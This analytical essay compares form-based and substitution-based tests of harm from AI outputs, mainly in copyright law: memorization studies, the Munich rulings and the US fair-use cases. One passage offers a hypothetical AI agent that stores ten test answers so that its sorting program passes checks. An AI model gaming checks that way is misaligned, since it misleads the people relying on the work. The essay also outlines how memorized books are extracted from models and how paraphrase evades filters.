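# Formal novelty and functional substitution as tests of harm from AI outputs

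## What are the two tests, and when do they disagree?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Judges, companies and safety researchers now often have to decide whether its output has done harm. They can look at what the output is like, such as whether a story repeats sentences from a protected novel or an answer contains passages from a banned manual. Or they can look at what the output does, such as whether people buy the story instead of the novel, or whether someone who reads the answer can now do what the manual would have let them do.

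A *test of form* judges an output by comparing its features with those of the protected or forbidden thing. A *test of substitution* judges an output by whether it takes that thing's place in a market or has the same effects. The tests often agree. For example, a scanned novel on a pirate site fails both. They disagree when a machine writes something that copies nothing but still substitutes for the original, or when a copy is too small or too poor to substitute for it.

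Neither test works until someone has named the *protected interest*, which is what the rule exists to guard, such as an author's incentive to write, the purpose of a task, or people's safety. Any two cookbooks share many features, so a test of form needs a reason to count some and not others. Copyright provides one. In an example from *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a paper on copyright and generative models, copyright may cover a cookbook's text and pictures but not the method of cooking a dish. Two books can therefore give the same steps for the same stew, as long as each author writes them in their own words.

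The substitution test needs the same care, because nearly everything new takes some customers from something old. If a reader wants one date from a history book and finds it in a search result instead of buying the book, the author loses a sale. But copyright does not cover facts, and *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's report on training AI models, does not count losses that affect no interest protected by copyright.

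### How a model turns a prompt into an output

The programs behind today's generative systems are neural networks. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a neural network as a mathematical function with a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which in modern systems run to billions. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, measures how well it does on them, and nudges the weights in whatever direction improves the result. For a language model the examples are text and the task is to predict what comes next. If the text is the line of *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", the adjustments make "people" a likelier continuation of "There are few", and so on to the end of the passage. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.)

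Developers repeat this over enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. They then usually train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions. They also filter the original collection before training begins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this filtering can help reduce copyright violations and remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

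A user then types a request, called the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce different outputs.

Most AI outputs are new in form, and the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that most contain no protected expression from the training data. But a model can also learn patterns so specific that they amount to the training text itself. It may then reproduce a passage nearly word for word, which engineers call memorization. The same system can therefore produce both copies and text that is new in form. Generating even fifty versions costs the user very little.

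### Four combinations

Form and substitution vary separately, which gives four cases.

| Output | Form | Takes the original's place? | Test of form | Test of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pirated copy of a novel | Same | Yes | Condemns | Condemns |
| A thumbnail in an image search index | Same | No | Condemns | Clears |
| An AI romance novel that a reader buys in place of a human one | New | Yes | Clears | Condemns |
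| An unrelated new work | New | No | Clears | Clears |

The pirated copy needs little comment. A reader who has the free file has no reason to pay for the book.

A thumbnail reproduces a whole photograph, so a strict comparison of features counts it as a copy, but people use it to find the photograph, not to replace it. Google's search of scanned books works in much the same way, and its limits illustrate how a service can copy without substituting. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a search showed at most three snippets of a book, each about an eighth of a page long, and repeating the search showed the same three. Google also blocked one page in ten and turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a snippet may be all the reader wants. A snippet of a novel is as faithful a copy as a snippet of a dictionary, but only the dictionary snippet is likely to save someone from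 buying the book.

For the AI romance novel, the results of the two tests are reversed. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026), an economics paper, includes a passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. In it, a woman and a boy reach a bridge, she listens and hears nothing, and they walk on. None of the passage appears in McCarthy's book, but anyone who knows the book will recognise the style.

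People already sell such work in romance fiction. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* reports that a Cape Town writer working under the name Coral Hart told The New York Times she had produced more than 200 romances with AI models and sold about 50,000 copies without telling buyers how she made them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy puts the output at 200 novels in one year, under 21 pen names. The sales figure is Hart's own, and it doesn't measure how many sales other writers lost. Some of her readers would otherwise have bought a human author's romance, and only those sales are substitution. Others would have bought nothing, and some probably bought both. Demand lost to many new works that copy nothing protected is usually called market dilution.

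Both tests compare an output with one particular thing, so "unrelated" means unrelated to that thing, and the result can change if the output is compared with something else. For example, one of Hart's romances is an unrelated new work when compared with *The Road* but a rival when compared with another writer's romance.

Liang and Lu set out the dispute over whether the law should do anything about works that are new in form but still take a human author's readers. Critics of current law hold that style is often the main source of a work's value, so protecting expression but not style lets AI systems displace authors and leaves those authors little remedy. Defenders reply that a right over style would be hard to define and enforce, and would give a few creators control over broad areas of style that later writers need. An example in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*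 (2025) supports the defenders, at least at first. If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland's romances and then write their own, they compete with her without infringing. Competitors take each other's readers, so a substitution test needs some further reason to call that harm.

Critics have suggested two such reasons. The first is that models imitate style so accurately, and at such a scale, that the old case for leaving style free for anyone to use no longer holds. The second is that the developer copied works to train the model, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* bases the legal claim on this copying. This second reason concerns where an output came from, which neither test takes into account. Liang and Lu propose a definition based on origin, under which an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training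 data. An output can therefore infringe without resembling any work, and one that closely resembles a book can be non-infringing if the model could have generated it from the rest of the training data.

### Which way substitution cuts

In all of these cases, the harm comes from substitution. The same is true of misuse, where someone uses an AI system to hurt people. A filter that blocked any answer containing passages from a known bomb-making manual would be testing form. It would allow an answer that gave the same steps in new words, even though that answer would be as useful to the reader as the manual. It would also block a harmless answer that quoted the manual's preface but none of its workable steps. Public safety depends on whether the answer can replace the manual, or an expert the reader doesn't have.

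Functional substitution counts the opposite way in specification gaming, where the harm is that an output fails to substitute for what was wanted. A *specification* is the written rule, reward or set of checks by which someone scores a system's behaviour, and *specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the specification without achieving what its author wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as writing and running code, for a program that sorts lists, and then checks the result on ten lists. A program that merely stores the ten right answers will pass, because it has every feature the programmer checks for. The only objection to it is that it cannot take the place of a sorting program.

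The novelist hopes the AI's output can't do the job of the work it is compared with, while the programmer hopes it can. A test of form gives both of them the wrong result. It clears the imitation novel because the features differ, and it passes the stored answers because the features match.

An AI output can benefit one party and harm another for the same reason. A company that has an AI agent rebuild a rival's software from scratch wants a full replacement, which is what the rival fears. Both agree on what the new program does. Whether the rival should have a legal claim depends on which interest the rule protects, not on how many customers the rival loses.

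### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Even if the harm comes from substitution, people test form, mostly because it is easy to see. A judge can compare two texts side by side, but cannot observe the sales an author would have made had the second text never existed. Similarity of form serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Relying on a proxy can be reasonable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals. Ideally, editors would know whether others can replicate a study before accepting it, but they cannot find out in time, so they ask a handful of reviewers.

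The standard problem with proxies is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates it with a story from colonial India that may be legend. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

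Manheim and Garrabrant write *G* for the goal and *M* for the proxy. A regulator who cannot see *G* admits whatever scores at least *c* on *M*. They describe four ways for this to go wrong:

- *M* may equal *G* plus random noise. Choosing the highest scores then also chooses the luckiest noise, and the goal comes out lower than the score suggests.
- Selection may push into a range where *M* and *G* no longer go together as they did in the cases from which the regulator learned.
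- The regulator's own action may break the link, as when someone picks a site for its wind and then builds so many windmills there that the wind changes.
- Other people, with aims of their own, may work on the measure.

Generative AI has made similarity a less reliable sign of harm. When writing was slow, a person who wanted a novel's readers without the labour of writing one had little choice but to copy. Someone who copied nothing had to put in months of work, much as the original author had. Close wording was therefore a reasonable guide to who was exploiting another's effort. But Lemley (2024) observes in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that generative AI makes an endless supply of new content available for essentially nothing. A publisher can now attract the novel's readers without the labour or the copying, so a low similarity score is no longer much evidence that anybody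 did the work.

Lemley is more concerned with the opposite error, in which a lawyer wrongly infers copying from a likeness. If two people each ask an image generator for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach, they will probably get somewhat similar pictures, though neither has seen the other's. The likeness comes from the shared idea and the shared model.

Deliberate evasion makes the problem worse. Someone who knows that a filter or a rival's lawyer will compare wording can ask for fifty versions and keep the one that differs most from the original while still reading well. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* claims that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. "Any" may be too strong, but sellers of romance novels do compete, and with a legal threshold for similarity they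 would know exactly how different their wording needs to be.

How much damage follows depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large mismatches occur. A high score remains good evidence if large mismatches are vanishingly rare, but if they are only uncommon, a hard enough search for high scores will find many of them. For a test of form in copyright, a large mismatch is a book that shares no sentence with its rival but still takes the rival's readers, and each such book used to take a person months to write.

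Tests of substitution also depend on proxies, because nobody can count the sales that never happened or the attacks that an answer might have made possible. Evaluators instead use sales ranks, reader surveys or scores on a practical exercise. People can game these proxies too, but they are closer to the protected interest and often harder to fake. For example, a seller can have a model reword a chapter in seconds but has no comparable way to restore a rival's sales.

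## How does copyright law decide that an output is too close to a work?

Copyright law mostly decides this with a test of form. In the United States, the owner of a valid copyright must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is *substantially similar* to the parts of the work that copyright covers. Judges therefore must separate those parts from the facts and ideas that anyone may use. Federal judge McMahon (2025) went through these steps in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, in a suit that fourteen publishers brought against Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

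Lost sales play no part in this decision. They matter only if the defendant claims *fair use*, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The effect on the market is the fourth of the four fair use factors.

### Copying, expression and similarity

An author has to prove copying because copyright does not forbid creating the same work independently. If two people write the same short poem without seeing each other's work, neither infringes. The usual evidence of copying is that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a chance to see it, and that the likeness is hard to explain in any other way.

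In AI cases, a work's presence in the training data can show that the developer had access to it. A group of authors sued OpenAI over ChatGPT outputs based on their books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein held that the authors had sufficiently alleged actual copying by claiming that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT drew on them for its answers.

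Judges then set aside whatever copyright doesn't protect. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods, concepts and discoveries, however an author presents them. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists other unprotected material, including facts, short phrases, titles and the stock elements of a genre. It cites the case of an author named Nash, who sued CBS over a television show that used his research on the gangster John Dillinger. Nash lost because copyright covered the way he told the story, but not the history he had uncovered or even his theories about it.

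This rule exists because writers make new works out of old ones. Copyright gives authors an incentive to write by letting them control copies of what they wrote. If it also let them control facts, genres and techniques, it would stop other people from doing the writing it is supposed to encourage. The drawback is that a researcher who spends years finding facts can't charge the next writer for using them.

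The less protected material remains after this filtering, the closer a copy must be to infringe. A news report consists largely of facts, so its protection is "thin", and only a near-verbatim copy infringes. A novel with developed characters has "thick" protection, so even a thorough rewording can infringe. Haviv and colleagues point out that an element can lose protection once it becomes standard in an industry or genre, and that a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it.

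The last step is to compare what remains. Under the traditional "ordinary observer" test, two works are substantially similar if an average person would overlook their differences and conclude that one was copied from the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected elements, New York courts use a "more discerning" observer, who compares only the protected ones.

Copyright law sets no percentage at which copying becomes infringement. Cohere cited an earlier appeal, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, to argue that copying about a fifth of an article is generally too little to infringe. But McMahon noted that the judges in *Nihon* had expressly declined to set such a threshold and warned that nobody can settle infringement with a "simple word count".

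The ChatGPT passage in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* shows how the steps work together. In it, a woman and a boy reach a bridge, she listens, and they walk on. If OpenAI trained the model on the novel, McCarthy's estate could show access. A judge would set aside the adult and child on foot in a ruined country, since many stories of this kind have them, and the short, bare sentences, which any writer may use. That leaves very little of McCarthy's own expression, and no sentence matches one in the novel. The claim would probably fail, even if every reader of the imitation had bought it instead of the novel.

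Now suppose the model writes about a father and son who push a shopping cart south towards the sea, with two rounds in their revolver, and tell each other they are carrying the fire. The passage still shares no sentence with the book, but the characters and story are McCarthy's, and his estate would have a much better case.

### The dispute over style

The example assumes that style is one of the free elements, but Sobel (2024) argues in *Elements of Style* that the slogan "you can't copyright style" misdescribes American law.

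Sobel begins with Hollie Mengert, a professional illustrator. In 2022 a Reddit user further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on thirty-two of her illustrations and posted the resulting model for anyone to download. Its images had different compositions from Mengert's, but the overall look was recognisably hers. Sobel defines style as a combination of expressive choices. Each choice may be free to copy on its own, but the combination may be protected expression. The combination can extend across several pictures, because courts regularly find protected expression in a group of works taken together.

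Sobel claims only that courts sometimes protect style, and stops short of saying that the law should. He accepts that some styles, such as anime, are free to all, and cites a court that rejected a plaintiff's claim to own the anime art style.

In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, Bracha (2024) argues that judges should ask whether copyright covers the kind of thing taken before they ask how similar two things are. Copyright covers the expression in particular works and has never covered a creator's general style. A claim over general style therefore fails before the question of similarity arises.

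Bracha also argues that people make such claims because they fear that cheap machine production will displace human creators in the market for new works. Copyright law addresses a narrower problem, whether an artist can recoup the cost of making a specific work. If Bracha is right, the style claim is a complaint about substitution that lawyers have rewritten as one about form, because copyright law tests form.

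Sobel and Bracha both accept that an output can infringe by being too similar to a particular picture. They disagree about whether an artist can own what many pictures have in common. Sobel relies on court decisions, which are the right sort of evidence for a claim about what the law is, but his argument is mainly about visual art. To extend it to the McCarthy passage, a judge would have to treat a rhythm, a bare vocabulary and a bleak mood as one protected combination, although each is common in other people's fiction. For prose, Bracha's view seems the better guide to what a court would do.

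Sobel argues persuasively that the similarity test handles style badly. Judges are supposed to separate an image's protected elements from its unprotected ones and also respond to the image as a whole, and they find it hard to do both. Image generators are very good at reproducing the kind of likeness that people see at once but struggle to put into words.

### From legal test to measurement

A company whose model answers millions of prompts can't have a judge review each answer, so engineers replace substantial similarity with something a computer can count, usually matching sequences of words.

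The simplest version is a matching filter. An engineer picks a length, say ten words, and stores every run of ten consecutive words from the works to be protected. (Engineers call such a run an *n-gram*, where *n* is its length.) Whenever the model produces a stored run, the software blocks the answer or has the model try again. The length is hard to choose because a filter for three-word runs would block stock phrases that nobody owns, while a filter for ten-word runs would let through an entire novel with every tenth word changed.

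Researchers use similar matching to find out what a model has memorized. The most detailed study of books is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the researchers could calculate the probability of each token directly instead of sampling thousands of answers.

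They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Such products shrink quickly. Even if the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all fifty right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated this calculation every ten characters through the book. Their main measure, *coverage*, is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted 50-token stretch.

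Cooper and colleagues also tested whether a good model could predict the next fifty tokens of a book without having been trained on it. They ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after the Llama models they tested had been trained, and extracted nothing except copyright notices and famous quotations. For one of these novels, the probability of generating any given passage was always below a ten-trillionth of one percent.

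In all, they tested 200 books on 14 models. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table gives coverage for two books at a stricter threshold of 1%. All three models were trained on a collection that contained both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
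| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rises to about 96.3%. The same model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. Across random passages from the whole collection, however, the researchers could extract only about 0.6% from this model. Such an average hides how much the model memorized of particular books, and defendants use figures like it to describe memorization as a rare bug.

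These numbers are also a lower limit. The researchers covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with prompts of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract a whole book at once. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for the most probable continuation, using the model's output as the next prompt. The only other text they supplied was a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

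This gives neither side in the copyright lawsuits a clear advantage. If a model contains a book, everyone who distributes the model may be distributing copies of the book, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. But whether a model contains a book varies so much from title to title that authors will struggle to sue as a single class. Most of these copies are also very poor substitutes for the originals, and Cooper and colleagues doubt that people will use the method to read books for free, since there are easier ways to pirate them.

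### Is memorization the same as copying?

Haviv and colleagues object to using such experiments to measure infringement. They think memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

Extracting memorized text from a model is not sufficient to show infringement, first because much of what models memorize is free for anyone to use, such as phone numbers, facts and common idioms. Second, the person running the experiment often supplies much of the answer. Haviv and colleagues compare a PDF that any standard program can open with an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. They argue that only the readable file is a copy in the legal sense, although both hold the same information. They see extracting text from a model as more like recovering a deleted file with special tools and prior knowledge of its contents.

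The strength of this objection depends on the book. It works well against most of the short extractions, and Cooper and colleagues concede that anyone using their main method to extract a whole book would already need at least half of it for prompts. It is much weaker against *Harry Potter*, where the prompt was a fragment of the first line and the program was about a hundred lines of mostly standard code, so extracting the text was close to opening a file.

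A German court ruled on the question three months before Haviv and colleagues published their paper. GEMA, the society that collects music royalties in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA based its case on simple queries that ChatGPT answered with large parts of the lyrics word for word. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely found for GEMA and upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

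The court found that both ChatGPT's outputs and the model itself infringed copyright. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges were convinced that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, a European rule that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The judges rejected this argument because lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis.

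The case was easy to decide with a test of form because song lyrics are short and highly expressive, the match was close, and users needed no special technique to obtain it. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on a model that yields a passage only after a thousand carefully chosen prompts. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that, to comply, providers may need filters that block reproductions, along with licences or retraining.

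The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still open on 31 July 2026. On that day the same Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company that generates music from text prompts. The case concerned six well-known songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. The court barred Suno from reproducing certain works, or training its model on them, without permission. That ruling was not final either. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay the composers damages, although *KI-Urteil* describes the question of payment as not yet finally settled.

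### Plots, characters and summaries

Haviv and colleagues' other claim, that an output can infringe without any memorized text, is harder to dispute. They show images of Super Mario in new poses, styles and scenes that, as far as they know, were not in the training data. Anyone may draw a video game plumber, but these pictures are plainly of Nintendo's, and copyright in a distinctive character covers new pictures of that character. Language models can do the same with fiction by continuing a story with its characters and relationships intact but none of its sentences, and a filter that looks for matching text would not catch this.

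Haviv and colleagues therefore want engineers to examine outputs instead of searching models for stored text. Engineers would ask whether an output resembles protected expression, literally or otherwise, whether the resemblance persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the original. These questions are closer to the ones judges ask, but they are much harder to automate. The answers are also only warning signs, because they don't settle defences such as fair use.

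Two New York rulings from late 2025 show what judges look for when the wording has changed. In the authors' case against OpenAI, decided on 27 October, Judge Stein considered ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its outline for an alternative sequel. OpenAI argued that the outputs were not substantially similar to the books and asked the court to dismiss the claim, but Stein refused. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his view that the summary conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of the novel by repeating its plot, characters and themes. A jury could find the summary substantially similar even though it left out many of the book's twists.

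Stein decided only that the claim could go ahead, and took no position on fair use. The judge also relied on just two outputs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025) reproduces a passage of the opinion in which Stein observed that most of the others were much less detailed. A two-sentence description of the plot may well be safe, but nobody yet knows how long a summary can be and remain safe.

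OpenAI had pointed to an earlier decision in which Stein found that AI summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. Stein distinguished that decision because the summaries repeated only unprotected elements, such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Retelling a novel's plot takes something that belongs to the novelist, who invented it, whereas anyone may repeat the facts in a news article.

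On 13 November McMahon considered news summaries in the Cohere case. Cohere's system can look up current web pages before it answers, and the publishers alleged that it then delivered full copies, long excerpts or "substitutive summaries" of their articles. Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the part of the claim about summaries, arguing that they put facts anyone may use into new sentences.

McMahon agreed that Cohere was entitled to republish the facts. But the publishers had attached 75 examples of its output, alleging that 50 included verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed copied wording with close paraphrase. When someone asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", for instance, the system allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. These examples were enough for the claim to continue, although McMahon, like Stein, was deciding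 only whether the allegations could go forward.

McMahon considered whether Cohere's summaries took the publishers' wording and presentation, not whether people read them instead of the articles, even though the publishers called them "substitutive summaries." If Cohere's system had rearranged the same facts and reworded every sentence, its summaries might have replaced the articles just as well, but the copyright claim would have been far weaker.

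Together with Stein's ruling, this means that a summary of *A Game of Thrones* is more likely to infringe than a summary of a news report, because Martin made up what the summary repeats. The result is odd because the news summary is more likely to replace the original. Someone who wants to know what happened at yesterday's council meeting can often stop at the summary, while few people would read a summary of the novel in place of the novel.

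## Can a work that copies nothing harm the market for the original?

In June 2025, two federal judges in the Northern District of California gave opposite answers to this question. Each case involved a company that had copied books to train a language model, and both judges held that the training was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June, Judge William Alsup thought copyright law was not concerned with competition from new books that copy nothing. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, decided on 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria thought such competition would often be enough to defeat a company's fair use defence.

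In these lawsuits, the alleged wrong is copying books to train a model, but the alleged harm comes from sales of the model's outputs, which may copy nothing. Suppose a novelist loses readers to Coral Hart, the Cape Town writer who sold AI-written romances. If Hart's books take none of the novelist's expression, the novelist has no claim against Hart. But the novelist can sue the company that built the model if it copied the novelist's books for training. Hart's sales become relevant only if the company pleads fair use, when the judge asks how its copying affected the market.

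### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells judges to consider four things when a defendant claims fair use:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work (a novel gets more protection than computer code)
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

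Judges weigh these factors together without a formula. The defendant has to prove the defence. Under the first factor, judges mainly ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character.

In 1985 the Supreme Court called the fourth factor the most important, and Chhabria still treats it that way. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objects that the Court's more recent decisions have abandoned a fixed ranking. The ranking matters a lot to AI companies because the first factor tends to favor training, while the fourth may weigh against it.

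The Supreme Court explained what counts as harm to a market in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parody can destroy demand for a song by ridiculing it, as a savage review can. The Court held that copyright doesn't protect a songwriter from this kind of loss, only from the loss caused by a work that takes the song's place. It also told judges to consider how the market would be affected if the same conduct became widespread, not just the harm caused by the defendant.

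*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made substitution part of the first factor too. Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. Warhol's portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but a magazine could use either to illustrate a story about Prince. The Court held that this shared purpose counted against the foundation, however much Warhol had changed the picture's look and meaning.

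In both cases the Court compared an original with one later work that had visibly borrowed from it. It has never considered a company that copies works in private and then sells a system whose outputs contain none of the copied expression.

### Three routes to market harm

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, brought the *Kadrey* case against Meta. The company had downloaded their books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated books for free, and used them to train its Llama models.

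Chhabria had no doubt that the training was transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, while they use Llama to edit emails, translate text or write code. The authors pointed out that Llama would imitate their writing on request, but Chhabria replied that copyright doesn't cover style. The second factor favoured the authors, whose books are highly creative. The third favoured Meta even though it had copied every book in full, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. With the first factor strongly favouring Meta, the authors had to win decisively on the fourth to win the case.

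Chhabria described three ways the authors might have shown market harm. The most obvious is *direct substitution*, where people get the book, or something very close to it, from the model. The evidence didn't support this. Meta's expert tried to force the models to reproduce the authors' books and never got more than 50 tokens. The authors' expert reached 50 tokens in 60% of tests, using the Llama model most prone to it. For comparison, Chhabria cited the ruling on Google's book search, where people could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book.

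A different plaintiff might have done better in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized hardly any of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but much more of *Harry Potter*.

The authors concentrated on a second argument, that Meta had deprived them of the fees it would have paid to license their books for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that use. If the missing fee counted as harm, the owner would win the fourth factor in every case. He therefore held that lost fees for a transformative use don't count, whether or not a market for such licences exists.

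That left market dilution, the loss of sales to a flood of new books that copy nothing protected. Chhabria reasoned from the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve people's incentive to write. A lost sale weakens this incentive whether the reader bought a pirated copy or a different book. *Campbell* limits the fourth factor to the harm of substitution, but Chhabria wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". For example, a romance written by a language model substitutes for one written by a person if someone buys it instead.

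Meta replied that no court had ever decided a case on this ground. Chhabria thought this was because earlier cases compared an original with one later work, and one vaguely similar book can't do much damage. Tools such as Google's book search could at most show people parts of the originals. A language model can generate millions of competing works, so an effect that judges could once ignore may now be large.

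Meta also argued that competition from lawful works is legitimate, and relied on two older cases about video games. In those cases, companies copied game console code to learn how to make compatible products, and the judges allowed it. Chhabria distinguished them because the companies wanted only the functional parts of the code, which copyright doesn't protect. A language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express themselves. It would write gibberish if trained on gibberish, unlike Google's book search, which would work equally well on books full of it.

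Chhabria expected dilution to affect some books more than others. News reports, gardening guides, and ordinary romances and spy novels looked vulnerable. Memoirs looked safer, since people choose them for who wrote them. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries might stop the next Christie from being noticed.

Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely argued dilution and had no evidence of it. Chhabria's views on dilution therefore didn't decide the case, and no other judge has to follow them. The ruling also binds only the thirteen authors. If a company did lose on this ground, Chhabria expected that it would usually have to buy licences, not stop training. The remedy would then be licence fees, even though the loss of those fees can't count as the harm.

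### The schoolchildren argument

The writers who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* made a similar complaint about its Claude models. Judge Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. He did not think the Copyright Act was concerned with this kind of displacement.

The comparison has force because nearly every novelist learned to write by reading other people's novels, and nobody thinks an English teacher harms the market for those novels by training new writers. Copyright exists to encourage new books, so it would be strange to treat them as harm to the market.

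Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", because teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. This only partly answers Alsup. His point was that competition from new works is the wrong kind of harm, and increasing the amount doesn't change the kind. Chhabria's argument also needs the premise that the fourth factor covers any substantial loss of sales to a replacement. The statute refers simply to the effect on the market, which allows this reading but doesn't require it.

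The analogy also leaves out the copying. Schools normally buy the books their pupils read. Anthropic bought and scanned some of its books but pirated others, and Alsup refused to excuse the pirated copies it kept in a permanent library. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) concludes that lawful sourcing is now a threshold requirement for a fair use defence in AI training. Chhabria, however, held that starting from a pirated copy doesn't by itself defeat the defence.

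The U.S. Copyright Office had taken the authors' side on dilution in May 2025, in the third part of its report on AI. It acknowledged that the question was new, but found nothing in the statute that limits the fourth factor to sales lost to copies. If thousands of AI romances are published, it reasoned, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances that the model was trained on. It also noted that a music streaming service that divides a fixed royalty pool according to plays will pay musicians less when machine-made tracks take a share of the plays.

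The Office's view is only advice, so judges can reject it. It differs from both judges' views on licence fees, as the table shows.

| Claimed harm | Copyright Office | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get the book or a near copy from the model | Counts | Would have made it a different case, but the authors alleged no such outputs | Counts, but Llama produced too little |
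| Authors lose licence fees for training | Counts where a market exists or is likely to develop | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| New works that copy nothing crowd out the originals | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts, but the authors had no evidence |

### Ross and UpCodes

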